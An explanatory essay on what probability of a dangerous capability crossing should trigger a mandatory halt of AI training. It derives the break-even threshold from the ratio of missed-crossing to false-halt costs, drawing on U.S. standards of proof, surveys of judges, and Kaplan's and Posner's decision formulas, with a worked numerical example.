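# How the costs of false halts and missed crossings set the standard of proof for halting AI training

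## The halt decision and the legal standards of proof

Some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would require a developer to stop training a model if it reaches a defined dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through building a biological weapon. Anyone who applies such a rule needs a standard of proof, which is how strongly the evidence must support a claim before the decision-maker may act on it. Courts have long used such standards, and decision theorists can derive one from the harm that each of the two possible mistakes would cause. The choice of standard matters because tests of AI models seldom settle whether a model has reached the threshold, and both mistakes are harmful. A needless stop wastes research time and delays any benefits from the model, while training past the threshold exposes people to the danger the rule is meant to prevent.

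Suppose that a group of governments runs a joint laboratory. Its charter requires the laboratory to stop frontier training (the training of its most capable models) for six months once a model's advice would give an untrained person a substantial chance of producing a weapon of mass destruction. Halfway through a training run, the evaluators test the latest saved copy of the model. It answers troubleshooting questions from a laboratory study about as well as human experts did. Some evaluators conclude that the model has crossed the threshold. Others suspect that it memorized similar questions from its training data and want to try new ones. A few think the test understates the model's ability, because nobody has yet given it tools or tuned it for the task. When the governing board asks how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold, their estimates range from 20 to about 70 percent.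 The charter carefully defines the capability but does not specify how sure the board must be that a model has it.

The board can halt or continue, and the model has either crossed the threshold or not, which makes four outcomes.

| | The model has crossed | The model has not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| The board halts training | Correct halt | False halt |
| The board lets training continue | Missed crossing | Correct continuation |

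A *crossing* occurs when a model in training reaches a capability level that the charter or law defines as dangerous. A *halt* is a compulsory stop to frontier training, for a fixed period or until the developer meets a stated condition. The board has to decide whether to order a halt without knowing whether a crossing has occurred, so it must work with probabilities.

Those probabilities change as evidence comes in. The *prior* is the probability of a crossing before the board considers the new evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Suppose earlier models had led the board to put a crossing at 10 percent, and a model that has crossed is six times as likely to produce this test result as one that has not. That factor of six is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by six gives 6 to 9, so the posterior is 6 in 15, or 40 percent. An evaluator who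 started at 4 percent would reach 20 percent from the same result, and one who started at 30 percent would reach 72 percent. The whole spread among the laboratory's evaluators could therefore come from their different priors, even if they agree on the likelihood ratio.

The *expected loss* of a choice is the sum of the losses in each possible outcome, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Each loss is measured against the right decision in the same circumstances. At a posterior of 40 percent, continuing has an expected loss of 0.4 times the loss from a missed crossing, and halting has an expected loss of 0.6 times the loss from a false halt. The two expected losses are equal at the *break-even probability*, 1/(1+R), where R, the *cost ratio*, is the loss from a missed crossing divided by the loss from a false halt.

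A standard of proof is different from a *burden of proof*, which determines who loses if the evidence falls short of the standard. American lawyers often use "burden of proof" for both, and *Burdens of Proof* (McCauliff, 1982) applies the phrase to nine different degrees of certainty. A rule for halting training needs a separate decision on each. If those who allege a crossing must prove it to 90 percent, the board halts only when the posterior probability of a crossing is 90 percent or more. If the developer must prove to 90 percent that no crossing has occurred, the board halts whenever that probability exceeds 10 percent. At a probability of 40 percent, a laboratory keeps training under the first rule and stops under the second, although both set the standard at 90 percent. When the standard is "more likely than not", the burden matters only for an exact tie, which courts resolve against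 the side that carries the burden, as Clermont explains in *Procedure's Magical Number Three* (1987).

### What existing pause proposals leave open

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests pauses further training of that model, along with the development and deployment of similar ones. Other developers do the same once they hear of the failure. Training resumes after the developers have analysed the capability, put safeguards in place and reached certain safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, which rely respectively on public pressure, a contract among developers, a shared auditor and a legal duty.

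Alaga and Schuett say that defining when a model "fails" is one of the most important and most difficult parts of their scheme. They want a very high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they also think it crucial not to miss models with dangerous capabilities. They leave open how to balance these aims. An expert survey they cite also leaves the threshold undefined. Of its 51 respondents, 93 percent thought that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but people can agree on that while differing widely on what counts as detecting them.

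A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, describes a broader family of rules called "if-then commitments." Under these rules, if a model has a given capability, given safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if they are not ready. The primer also describes company frameworks as of mid-2024, which the companies have since revised. OpenAI had a "critical" risk level at which further development would stop, Anthropic committed to pausing as needed, and Google DeepMind planned to put development on hold, or add protocols, if a model reached its evaluation thresholds before the safeguards were ready.

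In the primer's worked example, a crossing occurs when a model could give a malicious actor "a substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. "A substantial chance" refers to how often a person with the model's help would succeed, whereas the standard of proof is how sure the board must be that the model meets this definition. Drafters could set "substantial" at one in five and would still need to specify a standard of proof.

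The Carnegie Endowment primer offers a partial answer, a buffer that lets developers act when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is relatively near, without waiting until it is clearly present. This is sensible, since most practical tests are easier than the real task and can at best show that a model is still some way off. But while a buffer changes what evaluators have to prove, it doesn't set how firmly they have to prove it, and the primer's only guidance on that is the word "suggest". These are two proposals among many, and another may well give a figure.

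### The standards that courts use

American courts have three main standards for deciding a case at the end of a trial. Clermont translates *preponderance of the evidence*, the usual standard in civil suits, as more likely than not. *Clear and convincing evidence* means much more likely than not, and courts reserve it for certain grave civil questions, such as fraud or the removal of parental rights. *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, the criminal standard, means virtual certainty. In principle there could be any number of standards between these, but Clermont thinks practice has condensed them into three because people cannot reliably tell finer degrees of belief apart. If he is right, a charter that set out seven grades of certainty would be hard to apply reliably.

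Preponderance is the bottom of that scale. No ordinary trial ends in a finding that the judge or jury thinks less likely than not.

Weaker standards of proof permit preliminary steps. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), a survey article in the journal *Judicature*, describes their uses. *Reasonable suspicion*, which the U.S. Supreme Court introduced in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), lets a police officer briefly stop a person or frisk them for weapons. *Probable cause* lets police arrest someone or search a house. Despite its name, it does not require a probability above one-half. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals has held that an officer's belief need not be "more likely true than false", and found the label perplexing. The same court places *substantial probability* meaningfully above probable cause. Judges apply this standard when deciding whether to hold a suspect before trial,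 and the court equates it with the likelihood of success that a party must show to obtain a civil injunction, an order to do or stop doing a specific thing.

The legal decision most like a halt may be an injunction. A six-month stop while evaluators run better tests resembles a preliminary injunction, which preserves the situation until a full hearing. A permanent ban on a line of models would be closer to a verdict. Someone who insists that a halt needs trial-grade proof, or that it needs only suspicion, has usually made an assumption about whether the halt is temporary or permanent.

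Courts have also lowered the standard when the facts would take too long to establish. In *United States v. Mastrangelo* (1981), which McCauliff discusses, someone murdered a prosecution witness and the judge declared a mistrial. The defendant argued that the state could not try him again unless it showed that he had a part in the killing. The appeals court said that nobody could reach a well-founded conclusion about a murder in an hour or even a month. It held that the trial judge needed only to have reasonably seen "a distinct possibility" that the defendant was involved. The dissenting judge called this a tortured analysis of the standard of proof, an understandable objection because the difficulty of proving something is an odd reason to relieve the state of proving it. But the trial judge had to decide what to do before the facts could be established, and a board with a training run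 in progress is in much the same position.

### How courts justified the standards by the gravity of error

With a lower standard of proof, courts acquit fewer guilty defendants but convict more innocent ones. In three decisions between 1970 and 1982, U.S. Supreme Court justices explained which standard a type of case requires by asking how bad each kind of mistake would be.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) concerned a twelve-year-old boy whom a New York family court found to have stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence in juvenile cases. When the boy's lawyer objected that the proof did not exclude reasonable doubt, the judge agreed but said that under the statute "a preponderance it is". He sent the boy to a training school for 18 months, a term that could be extended until the boy turned 18.

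The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt for any criminal conviction and for a juvenile finding of this kind. It reasoned that an accused person, if convicted, may lose his liberty and is certain to be stigmatized, so a society that values liberty and reputation should not condemn anyone while reasonable doubt remains. The Court added that people must be able to trust the courts not to convict the innocent. New York's highest court had called the difference between the two standards "tenuous". The Supreme Court disagreed, pointing out that the trial judge had made a finding under the lower standard that he conceded he might not have made under the higher one.

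*Addington v. Texas* (1979) is closer to the problem of AI evaluation. Frank Addington's mother petitioned to commit him indefinitely to a mental hospital. He conceded that he was ill but denied that he was probably dangerous, and two psychiatrists testified that he was. The U.S. Supreme Court said that a standard of proof serves to "allocate the risk of error between the litigants" and to show how important the decision is. The preponderance standard splits the risk roughly evenly. The justices thought this suited a dispute about money, but not a case in which a mistake would injure the individual significantly more than it could possibly harm the state.

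Addington wanted the criminal standard of proof, but the U.S. Supreme Court settled on clear and convincing evidence, for two reasons. First, the harms of the two errors are closer to equal in civil commitment than in a criminal trial. A wrongly released patient goes on suffering from an untreated illness, while doctors and family keep watching a wrongly committed one and have many chances to correct the mistake. Second, the need for commitment is harder to prove than a crime, because it depends on how experts interpret the facts and on what the patient is likely to do, whereas a criminal jury decides whether a person did a particular thing. The Court reasoned that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state held to the criminal standard might never be able to commit anyone, including people in desperate need of care.

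An evaluator who infers a dangerous capability from test scores is more like the psychiatrist than a witness to a theft. If no affordable test could raise the probability of a crossing to 95 percent, a charter with a 95 percent standard could never trigger a halt. But developers can cite the same decision. The court refused to let the state win on a bare preponderance, even though proof was hard to obtain, because of what the individual stood to lose.

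In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), New York had moved to end a couple's rights over their three children for neglect, and state law required only a preponderance of the evidence. By McCauliff's account, the majority compared the two possible errors by whether they could be undone. Parents who wrongly lose their rights lose any chance of a permanent home with the child. A child whom the court wrongly fails to free stays in foster care or an institution, but a later proceeding may still succeed and lead to adoption. The majority therefore required clear and convincing evidence. The dissenters weighed the same errors but gave more weight to the child's interest, so they considered a preponderance sufficient. McCauliff observes that both sides took the choice of standard to reflect an acceptable risk of error.

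Arguments over halting AI training tend to divide at that same point. In all three cases the justices raised the standard because they thought a mistaken finding against a person was worse than a mistaken refusal to make one. The same comparison can also lower the standard. If a missed crossing would do far more harm than a false halt, it recommends acting on a probability below one-half, a range where American law has named standards only for preliminary steps.

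### The numbers that judges attach to the words

None of these opinions contains a percentage. Researchers have instead asked judges what the phrases mean to them.

*Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) compared the answers of three groups. About 400 of the 1,200 state and federal judges on a mailing list had answered a questionnaire. Sixty-nine people on jury duty in Illinois and 88 sociology students answered many of the same questions after hearing a recording of a homicide trial. In 1978 Jack Weinstein, a federal judge, polled the ten judges of his own district while deciding what proof he needed to lengthen a sentence in *United States v. Fatico*, and he printed their answers in his opinion. In 1981 McCauliff sent a questionnaire to every federal district judge, circuit judge and Supreme Court justice, and 195 returned it. The most recent of these surveys, in *Legal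 Standards By The Numbers*, collected figures from 124 judges between December 2007 and April 2012.

The table gives mean answers in percent, with standard deviations (how far the answers scatter around the mean) for the most recent survey. The *Fatico* column gives the range of answers from the judges willing to name a number.

| Standard | *Legal Standards By The Numbers*: mean (standard deviation) | McCauliff: federal judges | Simon and Mahan: judges | Simon and Mahan: jurors | *Fatico*: range |
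|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 42.1 (22.5) | 29.6 | – | – | – |
| Probable cause | 49.7 (16.6) | 44.5 | – | – | – |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4 (5.4) | 55.3 | 61 | 77 | just over 50 to 51 |
| Substantial probability | 55.3 (17.6) | – | – | – | – |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4 (10.6) | 75.0 | – | – | 60 to 75 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90.1 (7.0) | 90.3 | 89 | 79 | 76 to 95 |

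The judges' averages for reasonable doubt barely changed in forty years, but individual judges disagreed considerably. In the survey by Simon and Mahan, the most common answer for reasonable doubt was ten out of ten, chosen by 106 judges, while 58 chose eight. Among the judges who answered McCauliff's survey, 21 gave 100 percent, a standard that no real prosecution could meet. One judge in the *Fatico* poll put the "clear, unequivocal and convincing" version of the middle standard at 90 percent and reasonable doubt at 85, even though reasonable doubt is the higher standard.

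Judges agree much less on the weaker standards. For reasonable suspicion, the range within one standard deviation of the mean is about 20 to 65 percent. The answers to McCauliff on probable cause ranged from 10 to 90 percent. If a charter said "reasonable suspicion of a crossing" without defining it, the outcome could depend mostly on who sat on the board that month. The 124 judges also placed probable cause (49.7 percent) close to preponderance (54.4 percent), although in law the first is grounds to investigate and the second is grounds to decide.

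People without legal training interpret the standards differently from judges. Judges took preponderance to mean a little over 50 percent, while jurors put it at 77 percent on average, almost as high as the 79 percent they required for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Eleven of the 69 jurors set reasonable doubt at 50 percent or lower. The governing board of an AI laboratory would presumably consist of engineers, officials and perhaps a lawyer or two, and the other members may take a phrase to mean 75 percent when the lawyer takes it to mean 51.

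Simon and Mahan also asked about 14 crimes. The legal standard is the same for all of them, but the judges wanted a 92 percent probability of guilt to convict for murder and 87 percent for petty larceny, while the jurors wanted 86 and 74 percent. Respondents seem to adjust the standard to the stakes even when no one tells them to.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these averages. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes its sample as a convenience sample. The judges were attending training conferences, not chosen at random, and all but three sat on state trial courts. They answered in steps of five percentage points, so the average of 54.4 for preponderance is largely a mixture of answers of 50 and 55. The earlier surveys have a different weakness, since judges who dislike putting numbers on proof were free not to reply. Sixty judges sent McCauliff their views by letter, and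 several explained that they could not think about proof in percentages. All the judges were also answering a form rather than deciding a case. One legal scholar whom McCauliff cites suspected that the judges in Simon's survey were reciting what they took to be correct doctrine, which may not match what they do on the bench.

### Whether numbers change decisions

Putting a number in the instructions seems to change what people decide. In experiments by Kagehiro and Stanton (1985), summarized in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, students decided mock trials under different definitions of the standard of proof. When the definition was in the usual legal language, switching from a lenient standard to a strict one made no difference to the verdicts. When it was a number (51, 71 or 91 percent), stricter standards produced fewer verdicts for the side with the burden of proof, as intended. A later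 review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reports the same pattern and adds that combining a legal definition with a number also had the intended effect. Its explanation is that a percentage, unlike a phrase such as "clear and convincing", has a known place on a scale from 0 to 100.

The evidence against verbal definitions is mixed. In a 1976 study of 645 students, Kerr and colleagues told some mock jurors that a reasonable doubt was essentially any doubt and others that it had to be a substantial one. Those who heard the "any doubt" version convicted least often, so words can shift verdicts if they differ clearly enough. Horowitz and Kirkpatrick found in 1996, with 480 adults eligible for jury service, that different instructions on reasonable doubt influenced the verdicts. Their participants put the prosecution's burden at only 61 percent. Together, the studies indicate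 that ordinary legal phrasing affects verdicts weakly and unreliably, and that a number has a stronger effect. All the participants were students or members of the public judging invented or recorded cases. It is unknown whether trained evaluators would respond to a number in the same way, though it would be surprising if they paid less attention to it.

Having to state a probability may make people more cautious. Simon and Mahan asked half of their jurors for a verdict straight away and the other half for the probability that the defendant did it, followed by a verdict. In the first half, 51 percent found him guilty, compared with 38 percent in the second. The corresponding figures for students were 20 percent and 9 percent. Each group had only 32 to 44 people, so either difference could be chance, but both were in the same direction, and Simon and Mahan had not predicted them. Such caution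 could make a halt either less or more likely. A board member who hesitates to put a high figure on a crossing may let training continue, while one who has to write down "15 percent" for a catastrophe may find it harder to approve the run.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, tells its authors to write "very likely" only for probabilities above 90 percent. In a survey of 556 people that *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes, however, respondents took the phrase to mean something between 65 and 75 percent. The researchers found that readers understood best when the text gave the word and the number together. A charter could easily do the same, for instance with "clear and convincing evidence, meaning a probability of at least 75 percent".

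That figure would be the drafters' own choice, because American courts have not adopted the percentages in these surveys as definitions of the standards. Some have mentioned 50.1 percent as the minimum for a preponderance, but that only restates "more likely than not". In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court described probable cause as "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Even Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who favored economic reasoning, wrote in 1988 that numerical estimates were unlikely to help juries. More than nine in ten of the judges Simon and Mahan surveyed opposed letting jurors' probability estimates determine verdicts.

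At least one court has nevertheless considered a number in deciding whether guilt was proved. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* recounts a 2004 case from the District of Columbia in which a woman identified a boy as one of the men who had robbed her and put her certainty at "seven or eight" on a scale of ten. There was no other evidence. The appeals court threw out the finding of guilt by two votes to one, and the majority relied partly on Simon and Mahan's survey to conclude that few judges, if any, would convict at 80 percent. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". Both sides said little about the difference between the woman's confidence in her identification and the probability that the boy was guilty. A halting board would face the same difficulty every time, because an evaluator who reports being 70 percent sure of a test result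 has not yet told the board how probable a crossing is.

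## How the two costs determine the required probability

Suppose the evaluators have agreed on a probability, p, that the model has crossed the threshold. The board can then compare its two choices. Let M be the loss from a missed crossing and F the loss from a false halt. A board that lets training continue loses M if the model has crossed and nothing if it has not, so its expected loss is p × M. A board that halts loses F if the model has not crossed and nothing if it has, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. Halting is the better choice when

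p × M > (1 − p) × F

Dividing both sides by F replaces M/F with the cost ratio, R:

p × R > 1 − p

Adding p to both sides gives p × (1 + R) > 1, and therefore

p > 1/(1 + R)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, p*. If a missed crossing is four times as bad as a false halt, p* is 1/5, or 20 percent. At 20 percent, continuing and halting both have an expected loss of 0.8 (0.2 × 4 for continuing and 0.8 × 1 for halting). At 25 percent, the expected loss is 1.0 for continuing and 0.75 for halting, so the board should halt.

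p* depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The board therefore has to decide only how many false halts would be as bad as one missed crossing. That question is still hard, but it is narrower than how bad a catastrophe would be in absolute terms.

### Why each loss is net of the right decision

The derivation assigned no cost to correct decisions, but the laboratory still loses six months of work when a halt is correct. Suppose the four outcomes have the following costs, in any unit the board chooses.

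| | The model has crossed | The model has not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| The board halts training | 4 | 4 |
| The board lets training continue | 12 | 0 |

A missed crossing costs 12, but halting would have cost 4 anyway, so the loss from the mistake is 12 − 4 = 8. The loss from a false halt is 4 − 0 = 4. R is therefore 2 and p* is one-third, the probability at which continuing and halting both cost 4 on average. Comparing the full 12 with 4 would give an R of 3 and a p* of 25 percent, which is too low. At 25 percent, the board would be wrong to halt, because continuing costs 0.25 × 12 = 3 on average, while halting costs 4 for certain.

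To put this generally, let *a* be the cost of a missed crossing, *b* the cost of a correct halt, *c* the cost of a false halt and *d* the cost of a correct continuation. Halting costs p × b + (1 − p) × c on average, and continuing costs p × a + (1 − p) × d. Collecting the terms in p on one side and the terms in 1 − p on the other, halting is cheaper when

p × (a − b) > (1 − p) × (c − d)

This is the earlier inequality with M = a − b and F = c − d. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) proves the same result for a judge who must find a defendant guilty or not guilty.

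The four-outcome version also covers halts that only partly work, for instance because other laboratories train similar models in the meantime. If the halt in the example averted only half of the harm of 12, a correct halt would cost 4 + 6 = 10. M would fall to 2 and R to one-half, so the board would need a probability of two-thirds before halting. If the halt averted only a third of the harm, a correct halt would cost 12, the same as a missed crossing, and the board would have no reason to halt even if it were certain of a crossing.

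These limiting cases also arise in law. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, notes that a jury should always acquit if the penalty is so severe that convicting even a guilty defendant does more harm than acquitting him. A jury that would rather convict an innocent defendant than acquit him should always convict. Likewise, a halting board member might think a six-month pause would do good whether or not the model has crossed. For that member F is negative, so they would vote to halt at any probability of a crossing, whatever the evidence about the model.

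Many legal writers compare only the costs of the two mistakes. DeKay objects that a scale of costs, like the Celsius scale, has no natural zero, so the ratio of two raw costs is meaningless. Adding 10 to every cell of the table changes the ratio from 12:4 to 22:14, but the choice is the same because the differences in cost between each mistake and the corresponding correct decision are still 8 and 4. Günther defends the shortcut for criminal trials by arguing that convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent both do perfect justice, so each can have a cost of zero. That defense doesn't carry over to AI training, where one of the two correct decisions has a high cost.

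The losses might also depend on the probability itself. Halting on weak evidence could damage trust in the board more than halting on strong evidence that turned out to be misleading, and ignoring strong evidence could be worse than missing a faint sign. DeKay shows that there is still a single threshold, at least if each loss changes linearly with the probability, although the legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued that such effects could leave a jury without one. The difference between halting and continuing is then a quadratic function of the probability p. Because halting is worse at p = 0 and better at p = 1, this function can cross zero only once in between. If the two losses also change at the same rate, the ordinary formula gives the break-even point, with each loss set at its highest value.

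### Kaplan's rule and Posner's injunction formula

The formula for p* comes from the legal scholar John Kaplan, who applied it to juries in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). Kaplan compared the "disutility" of acquitting a guilty person, Dg, with that of convicting an innocent one, Di. By his rule, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di) (lecture notes: MIT OpenCourseWare, *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, 2012). If a missed crossing replaces the wrongful acquittal and a false halt replaces the wrongful conviction, Dg/Di becomes R.

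Koppl (2018) points out in *Comment on Laudan* that the rule implies a lower standard of proof wherever a wrongful acquittal does more harm. The philosopher Larry Laudan used the rule to argue that juries should convict repeat violent offenders on clear and convincing evidence, since these offenders are more dangerous if acquitted. Koppl accepts the calculation's logic but opposes the proposal, partly because it would give police more reason to blame past offenders for unsolved crimes. A charter that made halts easier to obtain could create a similar incentive for a developer's rivals.

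Justice Harlan of the U.S. Supreme Court cited Kaplan's article within two years of its publication, in a separate opinion in *In re Winship*, the 1970 case of the boy and the stolen $112. He wrote that the choice of standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two errors. DeKay quotes a later scholar who traced the Court's whole doctrine on burdens of proof to Kaplan.

In the lecture notes, "disutility" covers anything a person cares about, so a user of the rule need not be a utilitarian. The rule does require putting all losses on one numerical scale, including losses that fall on different people. Tribe (1971) argued in *Trial by Mathematics* that mathematical methods conflict too deeply with other values of the trial process for courts to use them generally. Some of those values, such as the respect owed to an accused person, matter less in a decision to stop a training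 run. But comparing losses across people is, if anything, harder in that decision than in a trial, because a missed crossing could harm people who have no connection with the laboratory.

Richard Posner, the federal appeals judge who doubted that numerical estimates would help juries, put the same inequality into a judicial opinion. A manufacturer of surgical staplers had ended its contract with its exclusive distributor. The distributor sued, and the trial judge ordered the manufacturer to keep honoring the contract until the trial. On appeal, Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, reasoned that a judge who must act on an incomplete record should "minimize the costs of being mistaken". The judge should therefore grant a preliminary injunction when

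P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff from a refusal, and Hd is the harm to the defendant from an injunction. For a halt, P becomes the probability of a crossing, Hp becomes M and Hd becomes F. A plaintiff with a 40 percent chance of winning should get the injunction if a refusal would hurt the plaintiff more than one and a half times as much as an injunction would hurt the defendant. Under this formula, then, a judge can restrain someone who will probably turn out to have been in the right.

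Posner counted only irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of damages would not repair. A charter could not remove most of the harm of a false halt by compensating the developer, because compensation moves the loss to whoever pays and doesn't give anyone back the six months of research. Similarly, when Posner discussed the manufacturer's bankruptcy, he counted the expense of the proceedings as a real loss but not all that the shareholders stood to lose. He also added harm to third parties to whichever side it fell on. In a decision about AI training, that harm would be most of M, and a good part of F as well if patients or customers are waiting for what the model could do.

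Posner added that the formula was "not offered as a new legal standard". He meant it to aid analysis by summarizing the factors that courts already weighed, and he acknowledged that judges usually cannot quantify those factors. He applied it loosely himself. Estimates of the distributor's unsold stock ran from $10 million to almost $30 million, and he concluded only that the threatened loss was probably substantial. A board that adopts the inequality as a binding rule would be going further than he did.

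Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, gives a reason to think the inequality suits a halt better than it suits most trials. He derives a different rule for verdicts about past acts, which matter largely because anticipating them deters people from harmful acts and from some harmless ones. He arrives at the inequality above for decisions about what may happen next, such as whether to license a power plant or approve a drug. He defines the gain from a correct prohibition as the harm avoided minus any benefit the activity would have produced, so his losses are also measured relative to the right decision. On this view, even a small probability of disaster may justify refusing a nuclear plant its license.

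A standing rule about halts would also change what developers do before any halt. Kaplow makes this point about drug approval, which affects which drugs companies develop. A laboratory that expects a halt at a 1 percent probability may choose safer projects, or it may look for tests on which its models do badly. The figure 1/(1 + R) is right for the training run the board is considering, but someone drafting a standing rule would have to adjust it for these effects, and the adjustment could be up or down.

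### The standard that each cost ratio implies

The table converts cost ratios into break-even probabilities. It uses 90, 75 and just over 50 percent for the three trial standards, which are close to judges' average answers in surveys.

| Cost ratio, R | Halt if the probability of a crossing exceeds | Trial standard for proving a crossing | Developer may continue only by proving "no crossing" to |
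|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 90% | Beyond a reasonable doubt | 10% |
| 1/3 | 75% | Clear and convincing evidence | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | Preponderance of the evidence | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | None low enough | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | None low enough | 90% |
| 99 | 1% | None low enough | 99% |
| 999 | 0.1% | None low enough | 99.9% |

Every standard of proof implies a ratio between the costs of a false halt and a missed crossing. A charter that requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt makes sense only if a false halt is about nine times as bad as a missed crossing. Kaplow notes that the preponderance standard, applied to future conduct, treats the two losses as equal, and he expects them to be unequal in many cases, perhaps most.

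If a missed crossing is clearly worse than a false halt, all three trial standards are too high, because even the lowest, preponderance of the evidence, requires a probability above 50 percent. The lower standards used for preliminary steps don't help much. Judges put reasonable suspicion at 42.1 percent on average in one survey and 29.6 percent in another, which are the right thresholds if a missed crossing is about 1.4 or 2.4 times as bad as a false halt, respectively. If it is nine times as bad, a board that waits for reasonable suspicion, as judges understand it, will halt too late.

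A drafter can state the threshold in a familiar legal phrase by moving the burden of proof to the developer. At R = 9, the board halts when the probability of a crossing is above 10 percent, so the developer has to prove the absence of a crossing to 90 percent, or beyond a reasonable doubt. At R = 99, the developer has to prove it to 99 percent, which is stricter than the criminal standard as most judges interpret it. Moving the burden doesn't change the arithmetic, but a board may think it reckless to "halt on a 1 percent suspicion" and prudent to "continue only if 99 percent sure it is safe".

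Reversing the burden of proof does not justify changing the prior as well. Günther proposes that a judge who needs 90 percent to convict should begin the trial at 10 percent, to honor the presumption of innocence. The evidence must then be 81 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is not. The equivalent rule for a halt at R = 9 would presume a 90 percent probability of a crossing and require evidence 81 times as likely without a crossing as with one. If the evaluators actually believe that a crossing is 20 percent likely, evidence only 2.25 times as likely without a crossing is enough to lower the probability to the 10 percent threshold. Starting from the pessimistic presumption counts the danger twice, once in the threshold and again in the prior. A board that wants to minimize expected loss has no good reason to do this, though criminal courts may.

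### A worked example

To see how the choice of standard affects decisions, suppose that experience with earlier models puts the prior probability of a crossing at 20 percent and that the evaluators run one test. Scores for models that have not crossed follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Scores for models that have crossed follow the same curve, but with an average of 2. About a third of each group's scores fall more than one point from its average, so the two groups overlap. Kaplow represents the strength of legal evidence with the same kind of paired curves, which he takes from signal detection theory.

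For a score of x, the likelihood ratio is the height of the curve for models that have crossed divided by the height of the curve for models that have not, or e^(2x − 2). A score of 1, halfway between the two averages, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability of a crossing at 20 percent. A score of 2 has a likelihood ratio of 7.4. The prior odds of a crossing are 1 to 4, so the posterior odds are 1.85 to 1, a probability of 65 percent. Half of the models that have crossed score below 2, and for those the board's probability stays below 65 percent.

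A board that halts training when the posterior probability of a crossing exceeds t therefore halts at scores above 1 + ½ ln(4t/(1 − t)). For t = 50 percent, the cutoff is 1.69. A model that has not crossed scores above it 4.5 percent of the time, and a model that has crossed scores below it 37.9 percent of the time. In 1,000 training runs, 800 without a crossing and 200 with one, the board would on average order 36 false halts and miss 76 crossings. The same calculation applies to the other standards.

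| Standard for halting | Cutoff score | Chance of halting if not crossed | Chance of missing a crossing | False halts per 1,000 runs | Missed crossings per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always halt | – | 100% | 0% | 800 | 0 |
| 1% | −0.60 | 72.7% | 0.46% | 582 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 27.6% | 8.0% | 221 | 16 |
| 50% | 1.69 | 4.5% | 37.9% | 36 | 76 |
| 75% | 2.24 | 1.2% | 59.6% | 10 | 119 |
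| 90% | 2.79 | 0.26% | 78.6% | 2 | 157 |
| Never halt | – | 0% | 100% | 0 | 200 |

If a false halt costs 1, a missed crossing costs R. The expected loss per run is the frequency of false halts plus R times the frequency of missed crossings. For the 50 percent standard at R = 99, that is 0.036 + 0.076 × 99, which comes to 7.55 with unrounded frequencies. The lowest figure in each column below is in bold.

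| Standard for halting | R = 1/9 | R = 1 | R = 9 | R = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always halt | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | **0.67** |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.24 | **0.36** | 1.80 |
| 50% | 0.045 | **0.11** | 0.72 | 7.55 |
| 75% | 0.023 | 0.13 | 1.08 | 11.8 |
| 90% | **0.020** | 0.16 | 1.42 | 15.6 |
| Never halt | 0.022 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 19.8 |

In every column, the loss is lowest when the standard is the break-even probability, as the derivation requires. The table also shows that applying the wrong standard to a fairly good test can produce a larger loss than ignoring the test. At R = 99, a board that requires a preponderance of the evidence loses about eleven times as much as one that halts at 1 percent, and about nine times as much as one that ignores the test and always halts. At R = 1/9, the preponderance standard is too low instead of too high, and a board that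 applies it loses about twice as much as one that never halts.

The test helps most when neither loss is far larger than the other. It cuts the lowest achievable loss from 0.80 to 0.36 at R = 9, but only to 0.67 at R = 99, because one missed crossing then cancels the benefit of 99 correct continuations and a single score seldom makes the board confident enough to continue.

A developer would find the 1 percent row hard to accept. The cutoff of −0.60 is below the average score of models that have not crossed, so the board stops nearly three-quarters of the harmless runs. It halts even a model that scores exactly 0, although that score is 7.4 times as likely without a crossing as with one. Koppl objects to the same thing in criminal trials. If jurors start out 80 percent sure of guilt and need about 70 percent to convict, they will convict on evidence that leans somewhat toward innocence.

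In the example, though, the reassuring score does lower the probability, from 20 percent to 3.3 percent, but that is still more than three times the threshold. Kaplow gives a medical case with similar numbers, in which a disease is 20 percent likely and the test is completely uninformative. The doctor should still treat, because needless treatment does a hundredth of the harm of leaving the disease untreated. A patient might accept that reasoning for pills but hesitate over surgery, and a developer facing a six-month stop will reasonably ask for more evidence first. The calculation here assumes that the board must decide from one score, so it doesn't address whether the board can wait for a second test.

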